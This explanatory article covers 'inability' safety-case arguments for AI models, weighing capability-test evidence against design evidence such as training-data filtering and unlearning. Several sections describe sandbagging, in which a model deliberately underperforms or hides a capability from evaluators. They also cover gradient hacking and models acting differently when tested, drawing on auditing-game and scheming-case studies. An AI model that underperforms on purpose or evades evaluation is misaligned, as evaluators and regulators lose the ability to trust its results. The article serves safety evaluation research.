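# Designed and tested inability: two kinds of evidence that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

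## What is an inability argument?

An inability argument is an argument that an AI model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a particular harm. For example, a company about to release a language model might claim that the model cannot help a person without scientific training make a biological weapon, whatever that person types into it. If the claim is true, the company does not also have to show that the model would refuse the request or that a monitor would catch it. The usual evidence is a set of tests that the model failed. The way the company built the model can also be evidence. For instance, the company may have removed the dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learned from it. It is unsettled how much this second kind of evidence adds to the first, and whether it can ever replace it.

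### Safety cases

Inability arguments usually form part of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Developers in energy, petrochemicals and transport once assured safety by following fixed rules of product design. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not make developers examine the safety of their own systems comprehensively, and safety cases emerged as the alternative. The nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicle industries now use them. The system is assumed to be unsafe unless the case shows otherwise. Typically the developer writes the case before a major decision such as release, an independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides.

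Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case is about outcomes. Even if a developer followed a good process or met a design standard, the case still has to include an explanation of why that makes harm unlikely enough. (In their illustrative sketch, "enough" means a probability below one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more.) A developer arguing from how a model was made therefore has to explain what a statement about process, such as "we filtered the training data", implies about risk. Critics think safety cases give false assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective.

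A common notation, explained in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the world. The claims at the top of a case tend to be vague, and nobody can prove them directly. An example is "the AI system cannot uplift cyberattackers", where uplift means making someone more capable than they would otherwise be. An argument is the inference that connects a vague claim to narrower ones. Evidence supports the narrowest claims and can be almost anything relevant, such as test scores, expert opinion, a mathematical proof or development logs.

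Inability arguments rely mainly on two kinds of inference. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. For example, a system poses no cyber risk if it poses none through any of the attacks on a list, assuming the list is complete. Substitution replaces a claim with one that is easier to check. For example, a system is bad at finding software vulnerabilities if it fails a set of test tasks, assuming the tasks resemble finding vulnerabilities in real software. The notation records these assumptions as side-claims.

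The case should also list its defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. For example, Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model performs badly on. Listing this defeater helps people find a remedy, such as outside review of the choice of tasks.

Developers have begun to publish documents in roughly this form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its assessment of one threat, that models might act on goals their developer did not intend, into eight numbered claims. Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is in effect an inability claim. Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, is the kind of completeness assumption that a decomposition needs.

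### The standard structure

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the standard structure of the inability argument for AI. They illustrate it with a robber and a diamond: one reason to expect the diamond to stay where it is would be that the robber is an infant. The claim is a strong one. It has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the developer published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and removed every restriction on its use. The argument has six premises:

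1. A red team, meaning a group that plays the attacker, has identified strategies by which users or the model itself could cause the unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the model.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a model unable to do them would also be unable to carry out those strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after the developer has fine-tuned it for them, that is, trained it further on examples of how to do them.
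4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has at these tasks.
5. The model will remain incapable for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is competitive enough with real users, and with the model, at finding harmful strategies.

Evaluators use proxy tasks because the direct test would itself be dangerous. Directly testing whether a model can develop a bioweapon would mean having it try to develop one. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, the unacceptable outcome is that terrorists use the model to develop a bioweapon, the strategy is to ask a chatbot for detailed instructions, and the proxy task is for the model to answer more than half of a set of related questions correctly.

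The third and fourth premises concern elicitation, the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. They are needed because a model that fails a task may only have had the wrong prompt, so failure is weaker evidence of inability than success is of capability. Clymer and colleagues therefore also want a margin of safety, with the model failing at easier versions of the dangerous task as well as the task itself.

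*Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a plain-language account from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, says that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is already implicitly making an inability argument. It adds that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold.

Clymer and colleagues distinguish inability arguments from three other types. A control argument is that restrictions around the model prevent harm it could otherwise cause. The case for Claude Fable 5 in biology and cybersecurity has to be of this type, because Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 with added safeguards that block high-risk work in those fields. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would not cause the harm even though it could. A deference argument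 relies on the judgment of another AI system that has proved credible.

### A worked template: cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues turned the general structure into a template whose top-level objective is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template relies on testing for conventional attacks, but nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined. For novel attacks, it therefore relies on monitoring after release, with procedures for revising the safety case and quickly taking the model offline.

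For these, the developer draws up risk models, each of which combines a type of attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. It has to test at least the "easiest" ones, which require the least sophisticated capabilities, on the reasoning that a model that can't enable a basic attack is unlikely to enable a harder one. The template's running example is a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the model does not raise this person to the level of a more skilled attacker, such as a "cybersecurity apprentice".

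That is still too broad to test, so the next step is to choose proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. These are easy to mark automatically because the solver either finds the string or doesn't. One set covers finding vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. The passing score also needs a justification, and the best one comes from measuring how non-experts and apprentices do on the same challenges with only internet search.

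The last step is the evaluation. The model may work alone or with some hints from an evaluator, or human volunteers may attempt the tasks with its help. The chain ends with two claims. The first is specific enough for a test result to support: the model did not score higher than the apprentice baseline on the vulnerability-finding set. The second is that the evaluators did not under-elicit the model, either through too little effort or because the model deliberately underperformed (known as sandbagging).

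Every level of the argument has defeaters. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, which would leave gaps in the list of risk models. A hostile state may fine-tune the model on a private database of vulnerabilities and get better results than the evaluators could. Goemans and colleagues address the second problem by setting conservative thresholds, so that a moderate improvement in the field would not make the model dangerous. They present the template as a proof of concept, not a guarantee.

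Amazon's assessments of its Nova models contain many of the same elements, but for weapons instead of cyberattacks. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) first defines the threshold as expert-level, interactive instruction that goes materially beyond public sources and would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Amazon then combined automated tests with independent studies of human uplift. The automated tests include 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which covers topics such as pathogen handling and toxin synthesis. Nova 2.0 Lite scored within the range typical of frontier models, which *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) puts at roughly 40 to 90%. Scores in that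 range are not clear failures, so an inability claim for such a model has to be based on the more demanding tests.

### Two grounds for inability

Suppose one developer gives its model a long set of virology questions and the model gets them wrong. A second developer removes virology from the training data before training its model. Both can say that their model is unable to help with a dangerous virus, but on different grounds. The first developer claims tested inability, which rests on the model's failure at relevant tasks, while the second claims designed inability, which rests on a deliberate choice in building the model.

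The first developer has a test result but can't yet explain it. Perhaps the model lacks knowledge of virology, or perhaps better prompting would have elicited the answers. The second developer has filtered its training data, so it has a reason to expect the inability, but it hasn't tested the model yet. The filter may have missed some documents, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) treats as a real difficulty given the size of the datasets used to train leading models. The model may also infer some virology from the general biology that remains. A developer can have both kinds of evidence.

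Almost all published inability arguments have relied on capability tests. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) observed that developers were relying primarily on inability arguments, typically based on such tests. They noted in a footnote that one could "in theory" argue from an understanding of the system instead. Their example, which they call trivial, is that anyone who knows the architecture and training data of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text model, can conclude that it cannot process audio. They also cautioned that it gets harder to argue that a system lacks the necessary means as systems become more autonomous, because a highly autonomous system might acquire them.

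Inability is easier to show in the GPT-2 example than in the virology one, because GPT-2 has no input for sound. A model trained without virology still reads and writes text, and virology can be expressed in text. Whether that model is incapable therefore depends on how much virology it can work out from what it did learn, which only experiments can determine.

### How developers design inability

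Four methods appear in the literature, and they act at successive points in the making of a model.

The earliest is a decision to leave out training aimed at the dangerous skill. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of Claude Opus 5 (quoted in Willison, 2026) that it had "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8, though the model's cyber skills still rose as it became more capable in general. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 only as not optimised for cyber capabilities, which is a weaker claim because a developer can fail to optimise for a skill without trying to keep it out.

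Data filtering removes hazardous material before the model learns from it. It is usually done for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from a very large body of text. Most filters discard whole documents, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens (words and word fragments) because undesired passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents. Filtering is the method with the clearest record of use in released models. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of its two gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It reused filters from its earlier model GPT-4o and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. *Shaping capabilities* reports that most frontier developers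 do some basic filtering.

Capability localisation acts during training. The developer includes hazardous material in the training data but confines what the model learns from material labelled hazardous to a chosen part of the network, then deletes that part or switches it off. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a design in which each layer has a large core module for general knowledge and a small extra module for each sensitive subject. The label on a piece of training data determines which modules it updates. One trained model can then serve different users with different modules switched on. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) explains that localisation tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does, because when a hazardous document is mislabelled as harmless, some of what the model learns from it still ends up in the removable part. No developer appears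 to have announced a released model built this way.

Unlearning comes last, and changes a finished model so that it no longer shows knowledge it had acquired. Researchers use the WMDP questions to test for hazardous knowledge and to develop unlearning methods. It is unclear whether any released frontier model depends on unlearning. ITPro reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7, which could mean unlearning or several other methods.

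It is also unclear whether all of these methods belong under inability. Clymer and colleagues classified both data filtering and unlearning under control. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering, presents the result as a safeguard built into the model, whereas a developer who argues from designed inability treats the same filtered model as one that never had the capability.

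## What can testing alone show?

If a model attempts a dangerous task many times and never succeeds, this is evidence that it would rarely succeed if evaluators kept testing it in the same way. The more attempts it fails, the stronger this evidence is.

### What a run of failures proves

Let p be the model's true chance of success on each attempt, and suppose that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that the model fails once is 1 − p, and the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives is the solution of

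(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails all n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is roughly 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the bound in 1983.

Evaluators therefore need 299 trials with no successes to put the rate below 1%, and 2,995 to put it below 0.1%. Lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many trials, and no number of trials lowers it to zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) likewise notes that zero successes give an estimated rate of zero but do not prove that the true rate is zero. Even at a rate of 0.1% per attempt, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success.

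The bound suits tasks that a model can't pass by luck, such as the capture-the-flag challenges in the cyber template. On a multiple-choice test, a model that lacks the knowledge will still get some answers right by guessing, so evaluators have to compare its score with the score expected from chance.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), gives a more general method. The evaluator sets a threshold rate, then tests whether the observed successes are few enough to reject a true rate at or above it. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no successes, or 473 with one. Testing several capabilities requires more trials of each, because every test adds a chance of wrongly clearing the model. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive corrections for this, including the Bonferroni correction,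 which divides the permitted 5% error among the tests. With ten capabilities, each then requires 528 trials without a success.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also calculate statistical power, here the chance that a test clears a model whose true success rate is below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the model's true rate is 0.5%. The model has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a success, so a test that allows no successes will usually fail to clear it. They applied their tools to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited evaluations that reported a capability was absent were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied.

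In their sequential test, the evaluator checks after each trial how likely the results so far would be at the threshold rate and at some lower rate, and stops once one rate fits the results sufficiently better than the other. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average for the same guarantees. The evaluator has to adopt the stopping rule in advance, though. Someone who tests until the results look good can't use the ordinary formula, because it assumes a fixed number of trials.

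Kaur asks how much a clean result should shift the odds between two possible rates of harmful output. If the candidates are 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds of the higher rate. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a public benchmark) lowers the odds by only about a quarter. With 100,000 prompts, and a lower rate still half the higher one, a clean result lowers the odds by less than half once the higher rate falls below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur claims only that current evidence doesn't rule out a weapons-related harm being that rare, not that any particular one is.

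A better test helps more than a longer one. Suppose a skilled red team would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. A single unsuccessful campaign then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine, while a passive benchmark for a harm rate of 0.1% would need roughly 4,400 prompts to cut them as much. These percentages are illustrative, and it is hard to know the 90%, which is the chance that the evaluators would have found the capability if the model had it.

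### Errors that more trials do not remove

These calculations account for chance, but not for a test that is wrong in the same way every time. If a model fails 2,995 attempts at a task that doesn't measure the dangerous capability, the evaluators have established only that its success rate on that task is low.

Proxy tasks are one source of such error. A model that doesn't help an amateur on a multiple-choice test about synthesising a pathogen, the example in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), may still help in a laboratory. The tasks also have to cover every capability that matters, and Balesni and colleagues point out that there is no agreed procedure for ensuring that a threat model is complete. The general mathematical problem is not fully settled either. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, sets out to determine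 when testing only some tasks in a family is enough to support a guarantee about all of them.

Test results can support a claim about a model's performance on proxy tasks more strongly than a claim about its abilities in deployment. In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It argued that a model would need the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances, to cause such harm. It used Gemini's performance on proxy tasks as evidence that the model lacked these abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on the tasks, but only weak support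 for the claim that it lacked them in deployment.

They also doubted that severe harm requires so much stealth. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in 2012 an erroneous software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Neither involved concealment. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that Barrett and colleagues themselves set as the financial threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage exceeded it, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. If a model could do comparable damage through one accepted change to an important system, a low score on stealth tasks would offer little reassurance.

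Weak elicitation produces the same kind of error, because repeating a poor prompt gives the same misleading answer. Better methods may also appear after release. Clymer and colleagues note that language models became substantially more capable with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. They expect red teams will usually miss the best scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and check its work. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to establish upper bounds on capability as a basic limitation of evaluations. A developer can retest a model when new tools appear, but can withdraw it only if the weights are still secure.

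A model may also underperform deliberately, which would produce the same failures as lacking the ability. Some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being evaluated. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well evaluators could tell deliberate underperformance from inability. A red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and a separate team tried to identify which ones did. The second team classified one of the five correctly when it could not train the models and two when it could, which was still worse than chance.

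This was a hard version of the problem because the red team trained directly for underperformance and was trying to fool the evaluators. Taylor and colleagues think current models are unlikely to evade even basic monitoring. But underperformance can arise by accident, for example when a developer tries to remove a capability by unlearning and only hides it. The model's low scores then look like evidence that the removal worked.

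### Fine-tuning and its limits

The standard remedy for both weak elicitation and underperformance is to train the model on examples of the proxy task done well (supervised fine-tuning), then test it on new ones. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues called this method the gold standard for inability arguments. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes it as a strong approach and the most widely adopted one. If a model still fails after reinforcement learning, which rewards it for success, that is weaker evidence of inability. Reinforcement learning does not directly encourage intelligent exploration, so the model may never try the behaviour that would earn the reward.

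In the auditing game, prompting was unreliable, but fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of every underperforming model. Training on other tasks, or training the model not to refuse, did not work. A newer method, which alters the model's internal activity, can match fine-tuning. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) used this method to recover between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance in eleven models.

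These are good results, but they come from models that researchers had made to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that it may be easier to elicit capabilities from such models than from models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. They also derived all their models from a single base model and used tests with clear right answers, which many of the tasks an attacker would want done don't have.

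A model that fails even after fine-tuning may still have the ability. Clymer and colleagues give several possible reasons. The training run may have gone badly, or the examples may have been too few or too alike. The model may also be able to do the task by a method that the examples don't show. Balesni and colleagues illustrate this with physics problems that a model could solve either by deriving an exact answer or by writing a simulation. If all the examples are derivations, fine-tuning will steer the model away from simulation, even if it was best at simulation. Imitating examples from a less capable source may likewise lower a model's performance to that source's level.

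Long tasks add another difficulty. Evaluators can make training examples closely resemble a short question-and-answer test, but in a task with many steps, the model's own earlier actions soon take it into situations the examples did not cover. Balesni and colleagues leave open whether an advanced model could notice the difference and resume underperforming. They also discuss gradient hacking, in which a model would manipulate its own training to keep an ability hidden, though they consider this possibly far beyond the systems of 2024.

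Success after fine-tuning is also ambiguous, because the training may have taught the model something new. In the auditing game, fine-tuning sometimes raised the scores of honest models as well. For an inability argument, the cautious reading is that the capability is within the model's reach, whether the model already had it or learned it during fine-tuning.

### The margin of safety

Evaluators can't be sure they have found the most a model can do, so the usual response is to require the margin of safety that Clymer and colleagues ask for. If a model manages only a simple hacking exercise, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that exercise and carrying out a real cyberattack on its own. For GPT-2, the margin was so wide that nobody needed to worry about the details of elicitation.

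The margin must cover any capability the test missed, plus whatever the model gains before the next test. Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 60% and the model scores 30%. If better prompting and tools could add 15 points, and further training another 20, the 30-point margin is too small. Evaluators rarely have good estimates of either gain. They can extrapolate from earlier models, but Balesni and colleagues caution that some capabilities appear abruptly as models grow, and recommend testing each time general capability rises by a set amount.

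Barrett and colleagues object to relying on such intervals without saying what would make the argument stop being valid. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its danger thresholds, assuming that if a model stays below the alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will not reach the danger threshold. But situational awareness and some of the skills involved in stealth are also useful in a product, so the developer is working to increase the abilities whose absence its safety case depends on.

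The same problem extends to most dangerous capabilities. Clymer and colleagues judge that capability tests can be strong evidence for weak systems but scale poorly to more capable ones. They reason that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities too. An honest evaluator would then find no margin to report, and the developer would have to rely on safeguards, as Anthropic does for Claude Fable 5.

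### The same limit in software reliability

Engineers met a version of this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much testing would justify belief in such a figure. (In their problem the bad event is a failure of the software. In an inability argument it is the model's success at the dangerous task.)

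Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a piece of software and then watches it run without failure for a time t₀. Under one model of that ignorance, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so after 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should give even odds that the software will last another 1,000. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer must already have watched it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

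The observer could instead start with a favourable opinion of the system, but then most of the confidence comes from that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants even odds that the system will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in those odds from the start. Evidence about how engineers designed the system might justify such a belief, though Littlewood and Strigini thought the evidence available for software supported only modest claims.

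In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar result using classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for the first failure is over a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. A precise estimate would take even longer, because a single observed failure leaves a very large statistical error. Faster testing would shorten the wait, but a flight-control system handles about ten inputs a second in normal use, and tests could not run much faster than that.

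Evaluators of language models can test faster, since they can run many copies at once and need not wait for a flight to finish, but speed does not remove the limit on what testing can show. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Other doubts then became more important, such as whether the test equipment was trustworthy and whether the method for judging the outputs was correct. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them. How much testing can prove depends on the system and the evidence that engineers can collect about it.

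### Why developers still need to test

Evaluators who test a model observe the system the developer built, rather than inferring from its design what it should be like. If the model picked up knowledge that the developer tried to filter out, a test can expose the resulting ability even if no one foresaw how it would arise. A test can also expose an ability that comes from combining the model with a search tool, if the evaluators test the two together.

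A success in testing is also stronger evidence than a failure. Kaur shows that where harm is rare, a clean benchmark does almost nothing to distinguish a model that can't produce a harmful output from one that can. By contrast, if the evaluators' method gives a false alarm 1% of the time, one reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by about 100. The evaluators still have to rule out a lucky guess or an answer supplied in the prompt. Once they have, the claim that the model can't do the task is false, however carefully the developer filtered the data.

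## How does the argument change when the inability was designed?

A developer that removed virology from its model's training data can report that the model failed the tests and explain that it failed because it never learned the subject. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "knowledge-limited" claim, meaning that the model cannot access or infer information beyond the domain it is supposed to know. This definition covers several claims that can fail separately, since the model might have learned some virology after all, might look it up, or might work it out from the rest of biology.

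### The six premises

For a model filtered of one hazardous field, the full argument has six premises:

1. Causing the harm takes certain knowledge or skill.
2. The model can get it in only three ways: from training, from material that people or tools supply while the model is in use, or by working it out.
3. The developer removed it from every stage of training.
4. The model cannot work it out from what remains.
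5. Either something blocks its supply in use, or supplying it gives the user little extra help.
6. Nobody can cheaply train it into the model later.

The argument works by elimination. If causing the harm requires knowledge that the model can get in only three ways, and all three are blocked, the model can't cause the harm. The last premise extends this conclusion to modified copies of the model.

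Premise 1 ties the missing knowledge to the harm. Specialists could support it by tracing the steps of an attack and showing that every route depends on that knowledge. Clymer and colleagues think some strategies, such as autonomously developing bioweapons, depend on specific facts, but many others don't. For example, a model might get around its restrictions by persuading people to help it, and it may be impossible to remove the skills this takes without damaging the model's general reasoning. Hacking is also a difficult case because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* points out, strong coding ability is highly valuable for legitimate work but can also be misused in cyberattacks.

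This premise fails if a model can contribute to the harm without knowledge from the filtered field. A model that knows no virology might still help an attacker recruit someone who does. Balesni and colleagues face the same problem when they argue that a model can't scheme. Their argument rules out a model planting vulnerabilities in critical software only if doing so requires scheming. They note that someone might fine-tune a model to carry out such a plan even if the model couldn't have devised it.

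Premise 2 is that the list of sources is complete. It has some support from what researchers know about how models learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes some types of training data as disproportionately responsible for potentially dangerous capabilities. A missing source would make the premise false, but a more likely problem is that the sources combine. A few documents that the filter missed, a textbook that a user pastes in and some ordinary reasoning might together give the model the capability, even if none would alone. Evaluators who check the sources one at a time would miss this.

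The evidence for premise 3 is a record of what the developer filtered, at which stages, and how much the filter missed. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) argues that filtering has to catch nearly all the data that gives rise to a capability, and describes tracing capabilities to particular data as an open research problem. A filter that catches 99% of 100,000 hazardous documents still lets 1,000 through. A developer that filters its pretraining text may also put the material back later by fine-tuning the model on an unfiltered model's answers.

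Data can also be called "filtered" when the filters did not target dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters meant to reduce safety risks, which removed duplicates, personal information and content that was not safe for work. The developers left detection tailored to individual harms for future work. The report therefore gives no reason to think that Beam lacks knowledge of virology.

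Premise 4 is the hardest to establish in advance. The best evidence would be a comparison with a model trained identically except that the hazardous material was left in. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a large model may recover hazardous knowledge by recombining harmless facts, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from data that has passed a filter. There is already evidence of something similar in image generators. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), models trained only on images that had passed a safety filter still produced unsafe images. The rate was 23.1% when the training images were real images from the web, and changing the filter did not eliminate the problem.

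Unsafe pictures may be unusually easy to assemble from harmless parts, since a violent scene can consist of ordinary people and objects. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that filtering may work better against complex harmful behaviours, such as helping with weapons development, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. One would expect this difference if specialised knowledge is harder to reconstruct from the remaining data.

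Evaluators can check premise 5 by giving the model relevant papers or a search tool and measuring how much more its users achieve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) identifies online retrieval as a way for a model to acquire capabilities its training left out. The developer could keep the model offline, but the argument would then depend on that restriction, making it partly a control argument. It would fail for any copy of the model run without the restriction.

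For the argument to rest only on inability, the developer has to show that the model gives little extra help to a user who supplies the material himself. This is plausible for an expert who already understands the material, but doubtful for a novice who can't follow the paper he supplies, because language models are good at explaining difficult texts.

Premise 6 needs a measurement of the resources required to restore the knowledge. It says "cheaply" because an attacker with enough resources might still succeed. Siddiqui and colleagues discuss the objection that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected for anyone to remove one hazardous capability without degrading general reasoning. They accept that perfect removal is difficult, but reply that making the capability harder to extract still reduces the threat from most realistic attackers, whose resources are limited. A safety case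 that relies on this reply must specify which attackers it covers.

The knowledge could also return by accident. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that continues to learn in use and, after hundreds of conversations with biology professors, infers steps towards a biological weapon that it did not know before. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer who has published the weights can't effectively withdraw the model if it turns out to have the knowledge.

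### What changes from the tested argument

The tested and designed arguments both need a link between what the model lacks and the harm, and both need the inability to last. The tested argument also relies on the evaluators having chosen good proxy tasks and brought out whatever ability the model had, while the designed argument relies on claims about causes, such as what the training data contained and what a model can infer from it.

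The designed argument's main advantage is that it covers inputs nobody has tested. If the knowledge isn't in the model and the model can't work it out, no prompt will bring it out, including prompts that use techniques nobody has invented yet. Tests that the model fails support only a generalisation from the prompts evaluators tried. Future techniques could still weaken the designed argument, because a better reasoning method might let the model work out the missing knowledge, and a better search tool might supply it.

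Lee and colleagues describe a shift in AI safety cases from justifying a system by its design to justifying it by its behaviour, because developers discover what a model can do only after training it. Designed inability partly reverses this shift, because the developer tries to specify one thing the model will not have learned, though it still can't specify everything the model will be able to do. Lee and colleagues caution that deductive reasoning from a system's design needs stable premises and is rarely enough for behaviour that emerges unpredictably.

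A developer arguing from design may also have fewer abilities to rule out. Balesni and colleagues say that capability tests must cover every ability that could lead to the harm, unless poor results on the tested abilities reliably predict poor results on the others. A developer arguing from design needs to rule out only one ability, provided that every route to the harm requires it. A developer arguing from tests can do the same, as Google DeepMind did when it argued that severe harm from scheming requires stealth. Its reviewers then questioned whether stealth was necessary.

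In exchange, the developer has to defend more premises about causes, and doubts about them add up. Goemans and colleagues suggest assigning a probability to each claim in a safety case and combining these into a probability for the conclusion. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the six premises, the chance that all six are true could be as low as 70%, and would be about 74% if they were independent. The model may be more likely than that to lack the capability, because it can lack it even if one of the premises is false.

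Clymer and colleagues thought that capability tests scale poorly to more powerful systems. They gave nearly the opposite rating to removing knowledge by filtering or unlearning, which they thought provides weak to moderate confidence but scales strongly. They reasoned that some strategies require specific facts, however capable the model is otherwise. For example, some cyberattacks may be impossible without knowing something about the server's operating system.

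That example favours the designed argument, because nobody can deduce from general knowledge which operating system a server runs. Scientific facts are more closely connected, so a more capable model may be able to reconstruct more of virology from the biology it was allowed to learn. Premise 4 could therefore become harder to defend as models improve.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

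If all six premises are true, the model can't do the dangerous task. One clear success at the task therefore shows that at least one premise is false, but not which one. If the filter missed some documents, the developer can improve it and train the model again. This may be expensive, because ineffective filtering may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes. If the model worked the answer out from general biology, a more accurate virology filter won't help.

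A model's failure on a test supports the premises much less, because the model may be too small to do the task whatever its training data. The inability would then be real, but the developer's explanation would be wrong, and a larger model trained with the same filter might succeed.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it. A success at the dangerous task rebuts the claim of inability, but most problems with the six premises only undercut it. If an auditor finds 1,000 virology papers in the training data, the developer has lost its reason to expect inability, but the model may still not have learned enough from them to be dangerous.

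Design evidence is most useful for explaining why a model failed a test. The model may lack the knowledge, it may have knowledge that the evaluators failed to elicit, or it may be hiding what it knows. Repeating the test won't distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that hides it every time. Evidence that the model never acquired the knowledge counts against both of the more worrying explanations, because a model can't hide or fail to show knowledge it doesn't have.

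Suppose a reviewer who has seen only the model's failed tests puts the odds that it lacks the knowledge at 5 to 3, or about 63%. The reviewer then sees design evidence that is ten times as likely if the model lacks the knowledge as if it has it. This raises the odds to 50 to 3, or about 94%. These figures are invented, and the factor of ten would need support from experiments showing that similar filters keep knowledge out.

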